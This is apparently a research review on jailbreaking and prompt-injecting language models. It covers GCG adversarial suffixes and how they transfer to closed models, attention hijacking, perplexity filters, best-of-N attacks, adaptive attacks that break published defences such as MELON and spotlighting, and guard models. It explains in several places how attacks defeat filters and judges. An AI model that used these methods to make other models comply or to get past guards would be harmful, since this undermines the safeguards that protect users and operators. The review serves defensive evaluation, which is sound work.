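GCG made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests and reproduce 88 of 100 strings exactly. The second result is more impressive because it shows that an attacker can dictate the output word for word. AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on the harmful requests.

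Vicuna was also an easy target. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent it 100 harmful requests with nothing added, up to 15 times each, and it complied at least once with 83 of them. Llama 2 complied with only 7, so its results are better evidence about the attack. On Llama 2, one shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while separate searches for each request succeeded only 56% of the time. The shared search did better even though its task was harder, perhaps because averaging over 25 requests reduced the errors in the gradient.

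### Transfer to closed models

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, two optimised on the Vicuna models and one on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They then tried the suffixes with 388 requests on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
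| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes in a row | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the above suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction reports attack success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM 2 (a Google model) and 2.1% for Claude. The 84% does not quite match the table, and a third passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. Whichever figures are right, only GPT-3.5 was close to 84%.

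The headline figures also combine several attempts. In the last row, the attack succeeds on a request if any of four strings works, either one of the three suffixes or the long one made by joining them. The best short suffix worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 35% to GPT-4, which already complied with 8% of plain requests. PaLM 2's output was partly random, so the researchers checked eight replies for each string, or up to 32 per request, and counted a success if any of them complied. If every reply had the same independent chance of success, a 3.3% chance would produce PaLM 2's 66%.

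The 2.1% is for Claude 2 alone, which complied with 8 of 388 requests. Its predecessor complied with almost half. The team could still get some harmful answers from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms in the request with other words. They also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5. One author spent up to 30 seconds on each, changing "Generate instructions" to "Create a tutorial", for example, and this brought the success rate close to 100%. An attacker who combines a suffix with a little human effort can therefore do better than the automatic results suggest.

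### Why universality and transfer matter to a defender

Many defences of an online service depend on detecting an attacker's repeated attempts. The operator can limit how many messages an account sends, look for bursts of refused requests, or close accounts that keep probing. A suffix that transfers avoids most of these measures, because the attacker can search for it privately on an open model for as long as necessary. The service receives only the finished string, not those 256,000 tests.

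A universal suffix works with many different requests, so an attacker does not need to run a new search for each one. Other people can then use the suffix without understanding how it works. Many companies build their products on the same few models, so a suffix that works on one product may work on others, unless their operators have added different filters.

An operator can block a known string, but the attacker can easily make another. The team made its two Vicuna suffixes by running the same procedure from different random starting points. For *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes on a single small model to study how suffixes work.

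### What the suffixes do inside the model

Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. A suffix can therefore be somewhat universal even when it is optimised for only one request, but how universal varies widely between suffixes.

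Their proposed explanation centres on the markers that chat software places between the user's message and the reply, which are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to write. A model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. When the researchers cut the attention from the markers back to the suffix, almost every successful jailbreak turned into a refusal. Cutting the link between the suffix and the reply's opening words had much less effect.

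The suffix does more than make the reply open with "Sure". When the team wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves and cut the link again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes. They also did the reverse experiment, taking the attention output at the markers from a successful attack and inserting it into a failed one. In most cases, this made the failed attack succeed.

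To measure how strongly a suffix dominates the markers, they split the attention output at the last marker into contributions from each part of the input. If $Y$ is the total output in some layer and $Y_{\mathcal{T}}$ the part that comes from a set of tokens $\mathcal{T}$, the dominance score is

$$\hat{D}_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\langle Y_{\mathcal{T}}, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to one. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a jailbreak written by hand. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. The researchers call this hijacking.

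This fits earlier findings that jailbreaks move a model's internal state away from the directions associated with harmful content. If hardly any information about the request reaches the point where the model begins its reply, little is left to trigger a refusal there. But the request is still in the text, so the model can presumably use it when writing the rest of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues also cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which would help explain why an attack concentrated on the start of the reply works so well.

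Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to be more universal, but the correlation was moderate (0.55 in the most informative layer), so hijacking explains only part of the difference. The team used the link both to strengthen attacks and to defend against them. When they rewarded hijacking during the search, the average suffix worked on 9.5% of requests instead of 2.1% for Llama 3.1, and on 21% instead of 11% for Gemma 2. When they cut the 1% of attention contributions with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size, the success rate of a difficult set of attacks fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. The models' scores on general tests fell by about two points or less.

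That defence adds little overhead for anyone who runs the model, but the test did not include an adaptive attacker, who could search for suffixes that work without such concentrated attention. All three models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Another attack, DSN (short for "Don't Say No"), searches for suffixes that also make typical refusals less likely. In Luo and Han's tests, DSN suffixes worked on 97% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 42% for GCG. They did slightly worse than GCG suffixes on Vicuna, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so suppressing refusals does not reliably make a suffix transfer better.

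### Filters for improbable text

Most suffixes look like gibberish, which suggests an obvious defence: block any message that a language model finds very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. GCG selects tokens for their effect on the reply, regardless of how well they fit the preceding text, so its suffixes tend to have very high perplexity. Luo and Han list perplexity among the signals that input filters use.

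The average can hide a short suffix in a long message. Suppose that ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a suffix one of 20,000. A request of 20 tokens followed by a suffix of the same length would score about 630. If 980 tokens of ordinary text came before the same suffix, the message would score only about 23. A filter therefore has to examine short stretches separately, but many short stretches of legitimate text, such as passwords, part numbers and fragments of code, are also hard to predict. A filter strict enough to catch every suffix would block some of them.

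The attacker can also take the filter into account. Zou and colleagues point out that researchers have often tried to detect adversarial images and that their detectors have "universally failed", because the attacker searches for an input that beats both the detector and the model. The comparison may be too pessimistic for text, because requiring a suffix to read like normal language leaves far fewer tokens to choose from. But some of the suffixes GCG found were already partly readable, including one with a recognisable instruction to begin the answer with "Sure".

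An attacker can also avoid gibberish. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested prompt injections against AI agents handling tasks such as email and banking. They compared GCG with TAP, a method in which a language model writes and revises the attack in ordinary prose. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 24%, although GCG had access to the weights. One of TAP's successful injections read like an urgent order from a security administrator, which a perplexity filter would be unlikely to block.

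A perplexity filter is worth having where users send mostly ordinary prose, since it takes little compute and stops the crudest adversarial strings. It cannot replace a defence based on what a message means.

### How reliably suffixes transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether a suffix found on one model works on almost any other, as the July 2023 results had led many readers to believe. They repeated the search three times on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, and measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the rate of harmful replies. Measuring the increase matters for a model like Vicuna, which complies with some harmful requests even without a suffix.

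Transfer was patchy. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B, but the average increase was zero for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, and for one version of Starling. Developers had trained all three on preferences between replies. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the two sizes of Llama 2. Searching for suffixes directly on the larger model added only 4 points on average.

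Fine-tuned models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to attack. The search took fewer steps, and its suffixes worked more often. Some of these models would still have passed a test that only counts refusals of plain requests. Saferpaca, for example, gave harmful replies to only 2% of such requests.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 84% that the original suffix achieved on Llama 2, but the tests differed in several ways. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge the replies, cut each reply off after 64 tokens, and limited each search to 24 hours. They also chose a more varied set of requests, after noticing that 25 of those in AdvBench contain the word "bomb". A suffix optimised on a repetitive list will seem more universal than it is if it is tested on requests from the same list.

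They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They caution that OpenAI could have patched its models in the meantime. This is quite possible, since the original team had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about its preliminary results before publishing.

Zou and colleagues had suggested a reason for this pattern. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and work on images had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its copy. Zou's team proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes then transferred better to the originals. In a partial test in the same paper, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's output had the highest average success across a group of other models, but that average does not show whether Claude itself became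 easier to attack.

Meade and colleagues show that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes. This does not prove that such suffixes are rare, and they say explicitly that they do not claim this. An attacker can run the search many more than three times and keep the best result, and the wide spread among the suffixes for Gemma 2 suggests that this would help.

### Suffixes against newer models

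Later studies mostly found lower success rates. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports transfer rates of 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for GPT-4. The suffix may not have caused all of these successes, since GPT-4 had complied with 8% of plain requests in 2023.

Some early figures were also too high because of how researchers counted. A common shortcut is to count an attack as successful if the reply begins with certain words. GCG optimises for those same words, so the shortcut measures whether the search reached its target, not whether the attacker got anything useful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares this shortcut with GPT-4o's verdicts. On a very small Qwen model, the success rate was 93% by the shortcut and 63% by GPT-4o's verdicts. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, GPT-4o judged only 4% of attacks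 successful for AdvBench requests and 12% for harmful programming requests, such as a script that deletes a server's audit logs.

Luo and Han provide the clearest comparison of model generations because they include plain requests and give every attack the same number of tries. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded at least once in 15 tries.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffix |
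|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 42 |
| Llama 3 | 22 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-3.5 still had almost no defence against the suffixes. On GPT-4o they added 8 points, about the margin of error for a test of this size, and on Claude Sonnet 4 they did no better than asking directly. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so it could not have helped those models resist.

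Neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4 was robust against jailbreaks in general. In the same study, an attack that disguises the request inside a readable template succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, within 36 tries. The most successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4 that was built on optimised strings used a hand-written template and a random search, and reached 44%. The low figures for GCG therefore show that one method has stopped transferring well, but they would be a poor reason to trust either model against a determined attacker.

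Prompt injections show a similar pattern. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised with GCG on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could test its attempts on GPT-5 and refine them using the replies, succeeded about 5% of the time. They think this makes the need for access to the target model a meaningful barrier.

A September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, is weak evidence that suffixes still transfer to the best current models. It is an interview with Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop the 2023 attack and now runs Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The podcast's summary refers to jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". But it gives no model names, dates or success rates, and the description would also fit the 2023 results.

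Keeping weights secret now seems to protect a model against suffixes better than it did in 2023, but open-weight models lack this protection. The 4% on gpt-oss-20b is not very reassuring, because it was measured with an algorithm from 2023. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with full access to open-weight models designed new search methods that beat more than 30 existing ones. Carlini's question from June 2023, whether the models are strong or the attacks are weak, therefore applies to the newer low figures too.

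## Fixed tests and adaptive attackers: why the findings disagree

A fixed test measures how often a model fails on a particular collection of hostile texts, but someone who uses the model as a defence needs to know whether an attacker can find a text that makes it fail. A model can score very well on a fixed test and still offer almost no protection, which is the main reason the two bodies of research seem to contradict each other.

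### Average error and the worst input

Since a chat model's replies are partly random, let $p(x)$ be the probability that it fails on input $x$. A fixed test with the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ estimates the average

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(x_j)$$

An attacker chooses the input himself. If $S$ is the set of all inputs that would serve his purpose, the defender has to worry about

$$p_{\max} = \max_{x \in S} p(x)$$

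Suppose that $S$ contains 10,000 inputs, and that the model always fails on one of them and never on the others. The average failure rate over $S$ is 0.01%, but $p_{\max}$ is 100%. A test of 500 inputs drawn at random from $S$ has a 95% chance of missing the bad input and finding no failures, but an attacker who finds that input will succeed every time they use it.

There are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes for a model like Vicuna. If only one in $10^{18}$ of them worked, there would be about $10^{72}$ working suffixes, but a random sample would almost never include one. The search program of Zou and colleagues finds working suffixes because it follows the gradient instead of sampling at random.

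The inputs in a test are only part of $S$, so the worst result in any test is at most $p_{\max}$. A successful attack therefore proves that a defence can fail, but unsuccessful attacks prove very little about its robustness. A developer can also train a model on attacks similar to those in a fixed test and bring $\bar{p}$ close to zero without changing $p_{\max}$.

The worst case matters less if a single failure does little harm. A spam filter is good if it misses only one message in a thousand. But if spammers can tell which messages got through, they will send more like them, and the filter's average miss rate will rise.

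### Failure, access and attempts

The early studies also counted different failures. Jindong Wang's test of ChatGPT counted wrong labels, while Zou and colleagues counted forbidden answers. A model might misread a film review full of typos and still refuse every dangerous request, or the reverse, so neither failure rate predicts the other.

The attackers' access and effort also differed. Jindong Wang's team tested ChatGPT once on texts built mostly to fool older models, while Zou's team searched for attack strings using a close relative of ChatGPT and tried several per request.

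The findings also disagreed less than they seemed to, because the favourable one only ranked ChatGPT against other models. ChatGPT made fewer errors than the nine others, but it still got about a third of the altered texts in AdvGLUE wrong. That result is compatible with almost any outcome against a determined attacker.

These problems persist. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not compare the published success rates of multi-turn attacks, because the studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report details such as the maximum number of turns and whether each trial starts a new conversation.

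### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

By the formula for independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has the following chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% \quad \text{after 100 tries, and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\% \quad \text{after 500}$$

A model that resists 99% of attempts sounds secure, but a script can make 500 attempts without much trouble.

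Tries are rarely independent, though. If the operator sets the model to always choose the most probable token, it gives nearly the same reply each time, so later tries add little. Requests also differ in difficulty. A 1% success rate could mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case 500 tries per request would still yield 1%.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent each of 159 harmful requests to a model up to 10,000 times, randomly scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding noise each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests on a single try. With random variations, it complied at least once with 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The researchers reviewed every apparent success by hand, but they also counted incomplete answers as successes.

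The formula for independent tries does not fit these numbers. A 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.5% per try, and then practically every request would succeed within 10,000. In fact 22% did not. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) after $N$ tries roughly follows a power law instead,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a $b$ of about 0.28, which means that each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the left-hand side. Progress slows down but doesn't stop. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers could predict the success rate after 10,000 to within about 4 percentage points on average, so a developer can estimate what a patient attacker would achieve without paying for the whole attack.

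Within 500 tries, the random changes brought the success rate on GPT-4o to 56%, about 22 times the rate for repeating the request unchanged. When a prompt that had worked was sent again, it produced another harmful reply only about 20% of the time. The search had found inputs with a much higher $p(x)$ than the plain request, but they were still far from certain to work.

### The lesson from image classifiers

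Researchers on image recognition had already learned how misleading a weak test can be. There the attacker starts with an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and looks for a slightly altered image $x'$ that maximises the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

In 2017 hardly any developers tested their defences against attacks designed specifically to defeat them, but by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether this had made the defences reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences, each based on a different idea. They defeated all thirteen and found that most added no robustness. They contacted the developers of every defence, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

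Many developers had tested their own defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without adapting those attacks to the new defence. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can then change which values survive, so the attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to alter the image. Attacks that rely on the gradient fail, but adversarial images may still exist. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks which use only the model's outputs can succeed in such cases.

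They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own attack. The problem of adversarial images remains unsolved. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on these images still gives real protection, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

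### Simple adaptive attacks on chat models

For a chat model, the attacker's problem has no limit on the size of the change. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, write it as

$$\text{find } P \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}$$

where $R$ is the harmful request and $P$ any prompt at all. One such prompt is enough.

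The attackers needed no gradients. They began with a hand-written template that can hold any request. Where they could see a model's next-token probabilities, they added a 25-token suffix, changed a few neighbouring tokens in it at random, and kept the change if it made "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. They also reused suffixes from easy requests as starting points for harder ones.

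Testing with only the standard template would have made two vulnerable models look perfectly robust. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and reusing suffixes raised it to 100%. The same template also had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for that model reached 72%, and 100% with the search.

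A model trained to resist one attack can remain vulnerable to another. R2D2's developers trained it to resist GCG suffixes, and GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests in one test. Andriushchenko and colleagues later gave the model an example of the unwanted behaviour to imitate, which worked on 90% of their requests without any search.

The Claude models did not reveal token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly attacked them through a feature that let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests for every version they tried, although attacking Claude 2.1 took up to 100 attempts per request and GPT-4, which judged the results, made several mistakes on that model. No single method worked on all the models, which agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues had found for images. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore argue that even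 a large collection of fixed attacks overstates how robust models are.

### Twelve published defences

These results concerned models with their built-in safety training. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences that other researchers had added on top of that training. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

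Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds text optimised to prevent harmful replies. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

Reinforcement learning was the main attack on four of the twelve defences. A language model wrote an attack, received the reply and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each test item and used the results to train the attacking model further. The attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two of the defences based on training, and 98% of the time against RPO.

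For the other eight, the researchers used an evolutionary search and a public contest. In the search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The table shows the search on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads material containing hidden instructions. The fixed attack is a single standard template from the benchmark. Figures are success rates in per cent.

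| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defence added, so a developer could have attached a useless defence, run the benchmark and reported perfect protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of only 13 or 14 queries in the first three rows and 20 for MELON.

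Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being designed for MELON. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description of the defence, the model learned to write instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

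More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote hidden instructions, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Both humans and the search attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, because it combines the successes of many people but counts only one run of the search. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

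The contest also shows the gap between average and worst-case results within a single data set. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, and against prompt sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, 0.2 to 0.3% did. Many of those submissions came from beginners or were repeats, so the average success rate is a poor guide to what a skilled entrant could do.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues report a similar outcome in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

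### When the attacker learns between attempts

Jailbreak and injection studies from different teams differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much adaptation contributes. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) kept everything except adaptation the same. In each of their 21 scenarios, a defending model has a job, such as reviewing a supplier or drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacking model controls part of what it reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. Three models played both roles in 945 contests, and scripts checked the output for a specific violation, such as a forbidden code.

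The table gives the share of contests, in per cent, that the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. More attempts alone would explain some of the rise, so a separate test on three scenarios gave every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

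The models also have opposite weaknesses that the totals don't show. Each model played 60 further contests in each of two scenarios. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away another user's password in half of the contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 5%. In the other, where an author's rebuttal claimed that the reviewers had changed their scores, Gemini accepted a paper it should have rejected in 43% of contests, and Opus never did. An attacker would pick the scenario that works best against the target model, so an average over all 21 scenarios understates the attacker's chance of success.

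A larger test, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), gave seven recent models 1,024 tasks involving web content with hidden instructions. The attacker started with a fixed injection and could revise it for up to 64 attempts. The third column of the table shows the calculated success rate for 64 independent tries if each had the same chance as the first. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | First injection | Expected from 64 independent tries | Measured after adaptation |
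|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 73 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 31 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 85 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 85 | 95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 31 | 95 |

Adapting the attack worked better than blind repetition would have against most models, and far better against Kimi K2. It worked worse against Sonnet 5, probably because that model's few failures on the first injection came from tasks that were unusually easy to attack.

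The fixed injections also put the models in the wrong order. Judged by the first column, Kimi K2 is more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5. Once the attacker could adapt, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven models and Kimi K2 the least. The difference was even greater for attacks that changed something in the application instead of only the agent's answer, which succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 91% of the time against Kimi K2.

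*AgentLAB* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen-3 against multi-turn attacks and also found that the attacks succeeded more often when they were allowed more turns.

Anthropic commissioned a test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The test ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, which reported that attacks aimed at that system succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a few trials. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that Rehberger called his samples small.

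### Whether the scores can be trusted

In jailbreak studies, a language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, so a high success rate is only worrying if those judgements are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such judges are often wrong about the output of attacked models. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, collected more than 6,000 replies and had people label them. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did only slightly better than guessing. Combining the judges did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

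Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 500 harmless replies have a 99% chance of producing at least one false success. The study corrects for these errors by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

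The study probably understates how accurate automatic judges are in general. People labelled only replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The harmless replies in the sample were therefore ones that this judge had misclassified, and other judges would probably misclassify them too. The sample contained few obvious refusals, which any judge would classify correctly. Nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed, so the study also can't measure how many successful attacks that judge missed. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, apparently because the percentages for harmful and harmless replies were swapped.

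How much this weakens the evidence for adaptive attacks depends on how each study checked its results. Andriushchenko and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to judge replies, though they also looked through the replies and got similar results from other judges. They concede that a reply with a perfect score may be of no use to an attacker, so their 100% rates are best read as showing that models nearly always complied, whether or not the instructions were useful. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks after seeing their attacking model learn to raise its score by repeating a phrase.

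Prompt injections are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or approved the payment. These checks also produce errors, but smaller ones. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in their 945 contests. A broader check gave 152, and a stricter one gave 97 by excluding cases where the model may have approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Across the three checks, the success rate after 15 rounds is between 10% and 16%.

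### Whether the attackers are unrealistically strong

One can object that real attackers don't work this way. Nasr and colleagues allowed hundreds of queries, gave some of their attacking models a description of how the defence worked and, when attacking filters, used the filter's confidence to guide the search. A real service might close an account after a few dozen suspicious messages. Someone who hides instructions on a web page usually cannot watch what the victim's agent does with them.

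Nasr and colleagues reply that the computer security field has long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to learn whether the defences work at all, and they don't consider a defence secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware. This is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust, but it is too strict for deciding whether to install one. A defence that costs thousands of dollars to beat may be enough against an attacker who stands to gain fifty dollars.

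In these studies, however, the attacks needed few resources. Half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro defended by prompt sandwiching took 14 queries or fewer. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run of 100 tries on GPT-4o, and the run succeeded on half the requests. The contest entrants got past every defence without knowing whether one was present.

An attacker who cannot observe the victim but knows which model the victim uses can often buy access to that model and develop an attack in advance. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences in fresh sessions. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different one. The replays used the same scenarios as the original contests, so an attacker who has to guess the victim's instructions and documents would presumably do worse.

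The objection holds for some of the test conditions. When the defender in Jain and colleagues' study could remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. Providers can also withdraw features that attackers exploit, such as access to token probabilities or the option to write the start of the model's reply. Neither measure helps much if the attacker can open a new session every time or write the attack in plain English.

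Fixed tests remain useful for measuring how well a model resists people who copy known jailbreaks from the internet, who may well be the majority of attackers. They are also an easy way to check that an update hasn't made the model vulnerable to old attacks again. For either purpose, the operator has to keep adding new attacks to the test set.

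## Chat models as filters and judges of other models' traffic

A guard model can stop attacks that would have worked on the chat model alone, but it usually gives much weaker protection once the attacker targets the guard as well.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard needs a policy that defines what counts as harmful. It can learn the policy from labelled examples, receive it in its prompt, or both. Meta trained *Llama Guard* on examples sorted into risk categories, and its prompt also lists those categories. The guard in *WildGuard* (2024) learned its policy from training examples that included both plain and disguised harmful requests. It judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Shieldstral, one of the guards tested in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), receives its policy in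 the prompt. The operator writes an instruction on how strict to be and a yes-or-no question about safety, and the software adds the text to be judged.

Some guards write out a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the software reads the word. For others, the software looks at the probabilities of the possible answers. If the guard has to say whether a text is harmful, the score is

$$s = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

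and the software blocks the text if $s$ reaches a threshold, which was 0.5 in most of Kanwat's tests. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones.

Guards differ widely in how much harmful text they miss and how much harmless text they flag. With no attack, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard missed 11% of Kanwat's harmful texts and flagged 28% of the harmless ones, while Google's ShieldGemma missed 72% and flagged 3%. Both were small versions, and the harmless texts included some that Kanwat chose because guards tend to flag them by mistake. In tests reported in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a guard called QGuard stopped every jailbreak but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

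Researchers have also proposed using ordinary chat models for this job. LLM Self Defense, a method from 2023, puts a finished reply into a new prompt and has a chat model check it for harmful content. Even the model that wrote the reply can do this, because the new prompt leaves out the jailbreak.

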